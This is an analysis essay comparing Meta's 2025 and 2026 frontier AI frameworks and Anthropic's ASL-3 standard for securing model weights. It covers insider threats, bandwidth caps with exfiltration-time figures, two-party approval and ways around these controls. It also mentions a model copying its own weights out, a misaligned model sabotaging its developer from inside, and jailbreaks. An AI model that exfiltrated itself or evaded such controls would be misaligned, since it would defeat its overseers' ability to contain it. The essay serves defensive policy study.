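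The need for secrecy is also a weak argument against an audit. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes how companies in other industries give auditors access safely. These companies issue temporary accounts that switch off automatically, show auditors only the information they need, and ban wireless connections on outside devices. The auditor can then publish a conclusion without revealing the defences.

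Meta had also said little about its weight security before 2025. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024 about their promises to the American government, which included protecting unreleased model weights. Meta scored 0% on that promise because the researchers found no adequate public evidence of security practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats or limits on staff access. Ten other companies also scored zero. The scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did, and Wang and colleagues accept that some may have kept quiet for security reasons. They think companies could probably say more without harming their security. Meta could have named the kind of attacker it wanted to stop without helping that attacker.

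## How Meta rewrote the pledge in April 2026

In the version dated 7 April 2026, Meta rewrote almost all of its table's row on critical-risk models, but still didn't say which attackers its security should withstand. In the change log at the end, Meta states that the critical threshold went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

| | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model critical | It would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment context | Continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario; or deployment could uniquely enable one, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment context |
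| Access | "strictly limited to a small number of experts" | "heightened access controls to model weights" |
| Who oversees access | Not stated | The Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, or both |
| What Meta must prevent | "hacking or exfiltration" | "tampering or exfiltration" |
| Limit on the protection | "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable" | The same |
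| Development | Pause, look for other barriers, and go no further until Meta has identified adequate mitigations | Proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |

### A wider definition of critical risk

Meta's main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being "a material factor" in the outcome. A model can be a material factor even if a rival's model would have served the attacker equally well. If two companies' models are equally good at finding zero-day flaws, neither company can any longer cite the other's model as a reason to give its own a lower rating. Such a model might have received a moderate rating under the 2025 definitions, but it would now be at least high risk, because the high rating covers any model whose deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario.

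Meta also redefined "net new" so that a rival's progress no longer shrinks the list of outcomes. An outcome now counts as net new if nobody can bring it about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". But Meta overlooked its definition of uplift studies, in which the comparison group still has "existing AI models". Meta also doesn't say how large a contribution must be to count as material. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about how to rate a model that saves a team of hackers one week of work in four.

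The larger change is that Meta can now rate a model critical because of harm that might occur while the model is still being developed, such as during training or while engineers build scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and lets it act. For chemical and biological risks, Meta defines critical partly as performance that could "meaningfully contribute" to a scenario before full deployment, "including scenarios involving weight exfiltration, internal usage, and model autonomy". The possibility of theft can therefore make a model critical, whereas in 2025 Meta first rated a model high or critical and then worked to prevent its theft.

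This is sensible but hard to apply. If a model released without safeguards would help someone make a biological weapon, it would help a thief just as much. Under a literal reading, nearly every model that is high risk in biology would therefore also be critical. In practice, Meta distinguishes the two ratings. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rated that model high risk before mitigations, and Meta released it after judging that mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Presumably Meta considers how likely a theft is. If so, a company that overestimates its security will rate too few models critical, leaving some without the extra protection that rating requires.

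Meta gives no comparable definition of critical for its other risks. For hacking, it sets out tests for a high rating but none for a critical one. One of those tests is whether the model can produce working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. Loss of control is a new category that covers people losing the ability to direct or shut down an AI system. Meta would choose between high and critical for this category after more threat modelling and "safety cases" (structured arguments that a system is safe), so an outsider couldn't work out the rating even with every test result.

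### What happened to the access limit

The 2025 framework limited access to "a small number of experts", and on the most natural reading the feasibility qualifier didn't apply to that limit. In the 2026 version, Meta instead promises to "initiate protocols for heightened access controls", and the qualifier covers those controls. "Heightened" means only tighter than usual, and Meta doesn't publish its usual controls. If a leaked document had shown in 2025 that 5,000 people could copy a critical-risk model's weights, anyone could have said that Meta had broken its promise. Under the 2026 wording, Meta could reply that it had tightened access because 10,000 people had it before.

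Some of the new wording is better. Meta now refers to access to model *weights*, so the promise no longer depends on whether using the model counts as access. The promise also now covers tampering, such as altering the weights to plant a hidden behaviour without taking them. Two named offices are responsible for the controls, but they also assign the risk rating and decide whether to approve deployment. Meta says it is developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework confidentially to the same two offices and Meta's internal governance function. The board of directors oversees compliance, but Meta gives no outside body a role in approving the rating or the controls.

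The odd difference between the high and critical rows has grown. Meta promises both access controls and "security protections" for high-risk models, with no exemption for cost, but only access controls for critical models, with the exemption. Meta probably didn't intend this, since it assumes elsewhere in the document that critical models need stricter measures. But it kept the exemption while replacing nearly all the words around it, so an oversight is a less convincing explanation than it was in 2025.

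Meta fixed one weakness in the 2025 framework, which had let filters lower a model's rating, and with it the protection Meta had promised for the weights. In 2026 Meta bases the ratings that determine security measures on the risk *before* mitigations, so filters would no longer have that effect. The second route to a critical rating is an exception, because it still depends on mitigations failing. Meta also gives a model a provisional high rating once it does well on simple hacking challenges, without waiting for the harder tests. This covers part of the period before the model has a final rating.

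### Whether Meta would still have to halt

Below the table, Meta says that the security a critical model needs, "including strictly scoping down access to model weights", is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development "requires broader team interaction with the model". Many people work on a frontier model at once, starting training runs, looking for faults and building tools around it. Most of this work would stop if only a handful of them could access the weights.

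This seems to amount to a halt. Meta says it will continue development only if its risk assessments are complete and it has "defined, implemented and validated" safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. In one respect this is stricter than the 2025 rule, which let Meta resume once it had "identified" adequate mitigations. Meta also removed the step that let it reclassify a critical-risk model as high-risk after finding another barrier to the catastrophe, though it can still revise its threat scenarios and re-evaluate a model.

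The table is more permissive. It lets Meta deploy a critical model only once the risk is down to moderate or lower, but lets it continue development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which Meta doesn't define. The best way to reconcile the two passages is to read "acceptable" as moderate or lower, because the longer passage is more specific. Meta could still argue that it chose a different phrase in the table for a reason.

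Two other edits would support that argument. In the introduction to the 2025 framework, Meta wrote that if it couldn't mitigate a critical model, it would "stop development and implement the measures" in the table. The 2026 introduction keeps almost the same sentence but omits the words about stopping. In 2025, Meta said it weighed benefits against risks for models below the critical threshold. It now says it considers both when deciding how to develop and deploy advanced AI, and it makes no exception for critical models. If benefits can influence which risks are acceptable, Meta might accept more risk from a more valuable model.

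The incompatibility also cannot guarantee a halt by itself. Meta only has to restrict access as far as is commercially practicable, and suspending work on a flagship model would be very expensive. Meta could decide that limits strict enough to end development were not practicable, and let a larger team continue. The only remaining obstacle would be the condition about validated safeguards, which has no exemption for cost.

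That condition would be difficult to meet if the danger came from theft. Suppose Meta is partway through training a model and finds that it could help a small group make a biological weapon. Meta rates the model critical because someone might steal the weights. Refusal training and filters on Meta's servers would do little against a thief, so Meta would have to show that a theft was unlikely to succeed even with the whole development team at work. But Meta itself has said that adequate security is incompatible with a team of that size. If it stood by that position, it would have to suspend most of the work until its security improved. If it decided instead that the larger team was safe, training would continue, and the public might never learn why.

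As an example of what it would require before releasing a model that could help with biological weapons, Meta says the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and 40% of the time when users try common tricks to get around its safeguards. Meta has published no test or figure for how hard it should be to steal the weights, and it names no level on RAND's security scale.

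### What Meta added

Meta promises that its weight security meets "a baseline of controls" against internal and external threats, but only for frontier models "we release". It doesn't list the controls or refer to a standard that does. It calls strong weight security "important" for models in development that might enable a catastrophe, but doesn't commit to providing it.

Meta promises to publish a preparedness report describing its tests and safeguards with each release of a frontier model. Each report must include an overview of how Meta protects model weights. Meta can leave out trade secrets but must explain why, as far as it safely can. It also promises to update a report promptly after a change that materially alters its risk assessment, such as a major incident involving the model. The theft of a closed model's weights ought to qualify, although Meta doesn't mention theft.

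These reports would not cover a critical model that Meta never released. For models in internal use, Meta promises to send summaries of its risk assessments to "relevant authorities" as appropriate, but doesn't say the summaries will describe security. So if Meta kept its pledge by holding back a critical model, the public would get no security overview for the model that most needed protection.

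The 2026 framework also mentions self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out by exploiting a security flaw. Meta classes this as an emerging threat scenario that it can't yet measure well enough to include in its thresholds, so showing this ability would not automatically raise a model's rating. Meta might still consider it in biology, where the definition of critical includes "model autonomy".

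Meta also promises to review and update the framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company isn't following it. The review must assess both the framework's adequacy and Meta's own compliance. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk confirm the result, so they approve an assessment of their own work.

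### A weaker promise or a more workable one

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published the day after the date on the framework, called the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" and described the added risks and the new reports. It didn't mention that Meta had dropped the word "Stop", a change Meta recorded in the change log on the framework's last page. Meta left two things out of that log: that it had removed the limit on the number of experts, and that it had revised the framework in July 2025. It also gave no reasons for its changes, although it says in the framework that updates will come with "a justification for the modification".

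There is a reasonable defence of the change. Because Meta widened the definition of critical, a ban on development would now affect more models, including some whose risks Meta could manage. A company facing such a ban would be tempted to avoid rating a model critical. Meta also counts safety training and testing as development, and that work has to continue, so "Develop with Mitigations" is a more accurate label than "Stop". The 2025 promise was also always conditional. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the original text, called the commitment "very high-level" and summarised it as a promise to stop only if Meta couldn't mitigate the risk.

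But that condition also weakens the defence. The 2025 promise required a lasting halt only when there were no adequate mitigations. Meta could have widened the definition, allowed safety work and still explicitly promised to halt in that case. In Seoul, it had promised not to develop a model if no mitigation could keep the risk below its threshold. Meta hasn't withdrawn that promise, but the 2026 framework's introduction leaves out the Seoul commitments, which the 2025 introduction mentioned.

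Meta improved how it identifies dangerous models but made its response to them less definite. The text below the table still implies a duty to halt, but readers have to infer it from a condition and an undefined phrase. The change to access is harder to defend. The wider definition of critical may justify letting more people work on some of these models, but Meta could have set a limit for each model and published how it chose the number.

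The revision seems to have drawn little published comment, although a similar change by Anthropic about six weeks earlier made the news. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed a binding commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its ability to guarantee safety. Stelling and colleagues found in December 2025 that companies' commitments had sometimes weakened over time "without clear justification", a description that fits Meta's removal of the expert limit well.

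Meta was still using the 2026 framework when it rated Muse Spark 1.1 in July, and it does not appear to have published a later version by early December 2026. Under its twelve-month rule, the next version is due by April 2027.

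## What Meta has disclosed about securing its Muse models

Meta does not appear to have rated any model critical, so nobody outside the company has seen how it would protect one. The closest evidence is how it has handled models in the tier below, high risk. Since April 2026, Meta has rated some Muse models high risk before mitigations, then released them after deciding that mitigations had reduced the risk enough.

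The first of these ratings appears in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026. Meta tested the model's general scientific skill in chemistry and biology, and its performance on what Meta calls bottlenecks, the steps at which people trying to make or use a weapon tend to fail. Muse Spark did substantially better than human experts on biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. It scored 50% on the biological bottlenecks, 67% on the chemical ones and 92% on the practical side of carrying out an attack. Meta couldn't rule out that the model would substantially contribute to a threat scenario, and rated it high risk.

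Meta then trained the model and set up its systems to refuse dangerous requests, added ways to deter persistent misuse, and began monitoring users' behaviour over long periods. The deployed system refused 98% of the requests in the BioTIER test, above the 80% given as an example in Meta's framework. Meta concluded that the residual risk was "moderate or lower" and released Muse Spark in its assistant, Meta AI. It reached the same conclusion about a variant of the model in June, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*.

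Meta rated Muse Spark's hacking risk moderate or lower. The model solved 65% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, with one attempt at each. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 93% in July, and Meta could not rule out that its hacking risk was high. Meta seems to have been cautious, because the new model succeeded less than 1% of the time on two harder tests, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 15% and 26% of the time, respectively. Meta kept the high rating for chemistry and biology. After adding safeguards for outside developers, who could now build on the model, Meta again rated the residual risk moderate or lower in every area.

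The ratings of Meta's later closed models are less clear. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). In October it launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, its most capable models, which build on larger base models, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). They are probably at least high risk before mitigations, since the weaker Muse Spark 1.1 was. Their release doesn't rule out a critical rating, because the 2026 framework lets Meta deploy a critical model after sufficient mitigation.

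### Five security practices

Meta describes its weight security in five bullet points, which take up less than a page of a report more than 150 pages long.

The first is a central inventory that records where each set of weights is stored and how it is classified, from the start of a model's life until after release. Meta also has a process for finding unregistered copies. The inventory may be the most useful of the five measures, because the other four can only protect copies that Meta knows about. Training a large model produces many checkpoints, and a late one would be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. Meta doesn't say how often it searches for unregistered copies or how many it has found.

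Meta also gives each checkpoint a sensitivity score and applies stricter controls to those with higher scores. This could close a gap in the 2025 framework, in which Meta promised protection only after it had rated a model. But Meta bases the scores on "a range of factors" that it doesn't name, and it doesn't say whether a high risk rating raises the score. It also doesn't say how it scores the "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, which it built for testing and never trained to refuse harmful requests. That version would be the most convenient one to steal, since the thief wouldn't have to remove any refusals.

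The third practice is access control. Meta describes it in one sentence, saying that it limits access to the weights "with read/write preventive controls and layered defenses". Read controls make the weights harder to copy, and write controls make them harder to tamper with. Meta doesn't say how many people have either kind of access, or whether one person can copy a model without a colleague's approval. "Layered defenses" is also vague, because it would fit any of RAND's levels from SL3 to SL5, which differ widely in how many layers they require.

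A central team at Meta continuously watches for unauthorised access, tampering and theft, and has tools to contain an incident. Muse Spark 1.2 has 816 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they would fill about 800 gigabytes, which a thief could move over a one-gigabit connection in less than two hours. Meta would need either to react within that time or to limit how fast data can leave. It doesn't give response times, mention a limit on output speed, or say whether it has ever detected an attempted theft.

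Finally, Meta has intelligence staff who study possible attackers and use their findings to improve its defences. The staff must have some view of who wants the weights and what those people can do, but Meta doesn't say which attackers its defences are meant to stop.

These are sensible measures, and they go beyond what Wang and colleagues found Meta had disclosed by the end of 2024. But the five points do not show whether Meta's security is excellent or mediocre. Meta does not report any outside tests of these defences or refer to a published standard.

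In its July report on Muse Spark 1.1, Meta covered weight security in two sentences and said that its approach continued to use "the same pillars". The new model was much better at hacking, so a thief would have gained more by stealing its weights. Meta may have raised the model's sensitivity score and tightened its controls in response, but readers can't tell from the report.

### Past failures

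Meta has lost control of restricted weights before. In February 2023 it offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread. The leak probably came from someone who had received the weights legitimately, so it is weak evidence about the security of Meta's own servers. It is better evidence about the limits of restricting access, because any one person outside the company with a complete copy could make the model public.

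More recently, Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that a flaw could have let a user of Muse reach sensitive internal databases. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that keeps one user's activity separate from everything else on the same hardware, and an "escape" is a way out of it. The flaw doesn't show that anyone could have copied a model, because access to internal databases isn't the same as access to weights. But a company that serves a model to the public has to keep the weights on machines that process strangers' requests, and it relies on this kind of isolation to keep those strangers away from the weights. Meta fixed the flaw before launch, though apparently not long before.

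### Why the risk rating depends on secrecy

Meta's finding that Muse Spark poses "moderate or lower" risk holds only while the weights stay secret. Meta assumed "a user without access to model weights", so it did not test malicious fine-tuning. The assumption is fair for customers but false for anyone who steals the weights.

OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. OpenAI trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles. It then compared them with its own and other companies' models. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" threshold for biological risk.

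Meta tested the helpful-only version of Muse Spark, which showed roughly what the model could do without its refusals. But Meta didn't try to teach the model new harmful skills, as a thief with enough data and computing power might. The model's "high" risk rating before mitigations could therefore be somewhat too low for a stolen copy.

A bigger problem is that almost none of the mitigations that lowered the model's risk rating would still work on a stolen copy, so the thief would have a model that Meta considered high risk before adding them.

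Meta also put off fully assessing the biological threat most closely tied to theft of the model's weights. It divides chemical and biological danger into three outcomes: people with low or moderate skill obtaining less destructive weapons, highly skilled groups obtaining weapons as destructive as known ones, and highly skilled groups developing biological weapons with new capabilities. Meta concentrated on the first two because it considered them most relevant to a chat assistant that outside developers couldn't build on. It thought Muse Spark might pose similar risks for the third, but left a full assessment until a future deployment called for one. However, a group with the resources to develop a new biological weapon is also more likely than most to be able to steal the weights, and it could do so before Meta deploys the model more widely.

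There is a good argument that stealing Muse Spark would have added little danger. Meta also ran its bottleneck tests on three open models, which it didn't name. The best one scored 56% on the biological bottlenecks, against Muse Spark's 50%, and matched it on carrying out an attack, but scored lower on chemistry, with 53% against 67%. Anyone who could download that model had less reason to steal Meta's. This argument gets weaker as Meta's closed models improve relative to open ones. Meta gives a different reason for its rating, which is that the safeguards work.

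Under the 2026 framework, the possibility of theft can make a model critical in chemistry and biology, but Meta rated Muse Spark only high. In its summary of the rating, Meta doesn't say whether it thought theft was unlikely or that a stolen copy wouldn't help enough. If Meta was relying on theft being unlikely, the rating depends on the five security practices, whose strength outsiders can't judge.

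### Publishing the weights

Meta has since released the weights of two of its Muse models. The first was Muse Glimmer, a smaller model derived from Muse Spark, in August. Meta decided that its framework didn't cover Glimmer, which was generally less capable than Muse Spark, but assessed it anyway and rated its risk moderate or lower. According to Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card, Meta tested the model in chemistry and biology but only inferred its ratings for hacking and loss of control from those of Muse Spark. The inference is mostly sound, since a weaker model should be less dangerous. But Meta also cited refusals and monitoring when it rated Muse Spark's hacking risk, and it can't monitor Glimmer when people run it on their own computers.

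Publishing Muse Spark Open, a much larger model, was harder to justify. Meta published its weights on 15 October. The model is Muse Spark 1.2 under another name, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows. Anyone can run it on two high-end desktop computers and train it further. Three months earlier, Meta had rated Muse Spark 1.1 high risk in chemistry and biology before mitigations, and had relied partly on safeguards around the model to reduce that risk. People who download Muse Spark Open can run it without such safeguards.

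In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta writes that it gave the model additional safety training because the weights would be open, and that the model met the company's thresholds for release. But *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can bypass such safeguards by fine-tuning the model. Meta may have found the new training hard to undo, decided that other open models already offered the same help, or found the model less capable of harm than its predecessor. It doesn't say in the announcement which of these applies, and it doesn't mention malicious fine-tuning. Meta referred readers to a model card for detailed results and said that a full evaluation report would be "available soon", so it released the weights, which it can't take back, before publishing its full evidence that the release was safe.

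Meta also said that it had evaluated the model under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a name it had not used in the July report. This may be the April framework with a new title, or Meta may have revised the text as well, in which case Muse Spark Open may have met different thresholds from those published in April.

Meta has less to gain from guarding the earlier Muse Spark models now that Muse Spark 1.2 is public, but it still has some reason to, because they lack the extra safety training and their helpful-only versions never learned to refuse. Muse Wonder is more capable than anything Meta has published. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that, on launch day, Meta had not said whether it would release the model's weights, a choice that also affects what it must file in Europe. While Meta keeps the weights closed, any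 rating that relies on filters and monitoring also depends on nobody having stolen them.

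## Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard

Neither Meta's frameworks nor its Muse reports name the attackers its weight security should stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed the attackers its own security should stop in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force when the company first applied its stricter protections to a model, in May 2025. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with one standard against misuse by customers and another against theft of the weights. ASL-2, the default, required security only to thwart "most opportunistic attackers", while ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

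Anthropic set two thresholds for ASL-3 security. A model would reach the first, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would reach the second, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic set no threshold for hacking and promised only to keep assessing it, so a model that finds zero-day flaws, as in Meta's scenario TS.2.1, would not have needed ASL-3 security for that reason alone.

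Anthropic had to show that a model was well below these thresholds or treat it as having crossed them. Under Meta's 2025 framework, by contrast, a model became critical only after Meta found that it would uniquely enable a scenario. For weapons, Anthropic compared people using the model with people who had only the online resources of 2023, so a rival's newer model couldn't make Anthropic's look harmless. Anthropic's testers also had to assume that someone might steal the weights, so they tested models without safety training and considered what fine-tuning could add. Meta assumed that users had no access to the weights when it rated Muse Spark.

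In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. It promised that if it did this, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

### Which attackers it must stop

| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3 | Not covered |
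|---|---|---|
| Groups outside government | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists, corporate spies | About ten groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-day flaws |
| States | Programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with new attack methods or by compromising an employee |
| Employees | Those without access to systems that process the weights | Those who have access or can request it, and those working for a state |

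The ASL-3 Security Standard covers attacks by a state-backed group that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies, but not attacks by that group once it starts studying Anthropic's systems in particular. So after a theft, Anthropic would need to know who did it and how before anyone could say whether the standard had failed.

Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That is plausible for a state with its own weapons programme, which would gain little from a model that can help undergraduates. But a state that steals the weights could also pass them on or lose them, and the next holder may be a novice of the kind the threshold covers.

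ASL-3 excludes "sophisticated" insiders, but Anthropic defines them by access rather than skill, so the exclusion covers more employees than the term suggests. It includes a new hire who can request brief access, but not a skilled hacker in the accounts department who can't. Someone who has no access but could request it fits the definitions of both the excluded group and the covered one. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders such as disgruntled employees, so ASL-3 falls short of SL3 on this point.

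All the attackers on the list are people. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version of the policy, objected that Anthropic had replaced "containment", which was supposed to cover a model copying itself out, with ordinary security. It conceded that the earlier policy had not really dealt with that danger at ASL-3 either. Anthropic has since widened its view, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes weight security among the measures for blocking a misaligned model inside the company.

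### The requirements one by one

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the specific safeguards it had set for ASL-3 with broader criteria, so that it could change its methods as it learned more. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a selection of the more than 100 controls that the company reports it then added to meet the criteria.

The first requirement is threat modelling, which means working out who might attack, what they want and how they would get it. Anthropic suggested using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers use. Its staff identified four ways into the company: employees' devices, suppliers, physical break-ins or coercion, and cloud systems. An intruder must then gain access to the weights and move them out, and Anthropic also planned defences for both stages. Outside specialists checked the list, and the company staged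 mock attacks to look for anything it had missed.

Anthropic uses access and perimeter controls to isolate model weights. It divides its network into segments, restricts where staff may store weights, and gives each role only the permissions it needs. A related requirement, lifecycle security, covers the software and hardware used to build models. Employees' machines run only approved programs, and engineers must cryptographically sign changes to sensitive code. Claude helps review routine changes, mostly to less sensitive files.

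Anthropic collects security records in one place, sends automatic alerts about unusual activity and sets traps for intruders. A non-binding plan it published in October 2024 included fake model weights as bait (Anthropic, 2026). Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so anyone who does is probably an intruder.

Resourcing is the only requirement with a figure. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees in "security and security-adjacent work", and in May 2025 it reported 5.2%. It didn't say which jobs count as security-adjacent, so outsiders can't tell how close the company was to falling below that range.

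Anthropic also promised to follow outside guidance "where appropriate" and named RAND's report on weight security among its sources, but it didn't commit to any of RAND's security levels. It holds several general certifications, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2. These are evidence that a company manages its security in an orderly way and that auditors have examined its controls, but they don't establish that it could stop a well-funded criminal gang from stealing a model.

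The audit requirement is weaker than its name suggests, because Anthropic only had to "develop plans" for audits and share the findings with management. It expected the audits to include independent checks of the threat model, tests of a sample of controls, and attacks by renowned security experts. By the time it activated ASL-3, outside auditors had reviewed its initial design for the controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic didn't publish the auditors' names or findings, and a design review doesn't show whether the controls were implemented well. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, do test how controls work in practice, but Anthropic didn't report what they found.

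Finally, Anthropic had to document how the protections would apply when a model ran on a partner's own systems. Anthropic said these partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders.

Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some of the controls had gaps when it declared the standard met. Anthropic was honest to disclose this, but a thief needs only one gap, and the company didn't say how many there were or what they exposed.

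### Limiting how fast the weights can leave

One of the new controls limits outbound bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the systems that store the weights. Anthropic considers it more experimental than the others. RAND recommends a hardware version at SL4. The model's answers are usually only a few thousand bytes of text, far smaller than the weights, so a cap that normal work rarely reaches can still delay a copy of the weights for days. Unusual traffic also alerts the security team, which can block it. The control can work even after an attacker has got past most of the other defences, because the attacker still has to transfer the weights out.

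Anthropic did not publish its bandwidth cap, so these figures are illustrative. The time needed to transfer a file is its size in bits divided by the cap. A one-terabyte file is 8 trillion bits, so at 100 megabits per second it would take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

| Assumed cap | One terabyte | Compressed to 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
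| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

The last column covers the case where the thief first shrinks the file by storing each number less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. The compressed model would work slightly worse but still be worth stealing.

Whether a cap is low enough depends on how quickly the security team can notice and stop a theft. If that takes 24 hours, the cap must be below about 93 megabits per second to protect the full file, and below about 23 to protect the compressed one. But the cap must also leave room for customers. A service that produces a million tokens per second, at four bytes each, sends out 32 megabits of text per second. If one cap of that size covered the whole service and a thief could use all of it, the thief could copy out the compressed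 file in about 17 hours.

A developer can get around this by giving each machine its own, much lower cap. It must then also monitor the total across all machines, because a thief who controls ten of them can finish in a tenth of the time.

In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough, over time, to make it very difficult to steal model weights undetected. Anthropic had already benefited from setting the limits, because it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It added that it might eventually need to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

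### Requiring a second person's approval

Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who needs to handle the model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

A stolen password is therefore useless without the key, and someone who steals both still needs approval from a colleague of the account holder. Since permissions expire, a hijacked account usually has no access. Monitoring is also easier because legitimate use of the weights should match a recent request, so any other use stands out.

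The control has limits. A busy colleague may approve requests without reading them, or two employees may work together. An attacker can bypass approval by exploiting a flaw in the software that enforces the rule. An employee with valid permission can also misuse it until it expires. Under the illustrative cap of 100 megabits per second, eight hours of access would be enough to copy 360 gigabytes, more than the whole compressed model. The two controls protect the weights well only if Anthropic makes permissions expire before someone could copy the model at the capped rate.

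### Claude Opus 4 and the change to the insider rule

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests related to dangerous weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic had not concluded that the model needed the extra protection, and it kept the right to withdraw the protection if further tests were reassuring.

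Eight days earlier, Anthropic had made the standard easier to meet. Until 14 May, the only employees it explicitly excluded from the threats the standard covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded any employee working for a state and any employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process weights. In its log of updates, Anthropic called this "a minor revision" to a footnote.

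Anthropic relaxed the standard a week before it had to comply, which makes it look as if it could not have complied otherwise. Anthropic didn't disclose how many employees can request access, so it is unclear how much the change matters. The change is small if only twenty employees can, but if most of the research staff can, the standard no longer covers the employees best placed to steal a model.

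Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It said the danger with weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, is more likely to cause this than theft is, and the few employees capable of theft add little risk. For automated research, Anthropic's main worry is a model that sabotages the company from inside, which generally doesn't depend on anyone stealing weights.

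The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks, because one employee who posts the weights online gives everyone a copy without safeguards. The LLaMA leak probably began in a similar way. Anthropic expected to be able to strengthen its filters against a new jailbreak within days or weeks, but nobody can recall published weights. Anthropic also wrote in its activation report that stolen weights would allow the long, unrestricted exchanges "central to our threat model".

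The argument about automated research is sound but incomplete. If theft matters so little at that threshold, it is hard to see why Anthropic required ASL-3 security there.

To its credit, Anthropic published the change before the release and quoted the old wording in its changelog, whereas Meta's changelog omitted the removal of its limit on experts. Anthropic also applies two-party control to employees who need access to the weights, but its standard no longer promises sufficient protection against most of them.

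### What the third version kept

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The latest revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The main change is that Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

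Anthropic keeps ASL-3 as a minimum, promising to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. It describes the filters and other defences against misuse in some detail, but for the security of model weights it mentions only "a number of noteworthy security controls". The policy no longer includes the list of attackers or the criteria for threat modelling, staffing and security audits. Anthropic says that specifying lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid".

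Anthropic still has to keep its protections as strong as they were, but it no longer has to show that they would stop a named set of attackers. Dropping two-party control without an equally good replacement would break its promise. An outsider would struggle to judge less visible changes, because Anthropic described only some of its controls in 2025. The company also promises to follow the practices described in its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, or to track and report noteworthy departures.

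The new policy changes far more for stronger models.

| Capability | Security under version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.4 | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping well-resourced teams develop new chemical or biological weapons | ASL-4 expected | At least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
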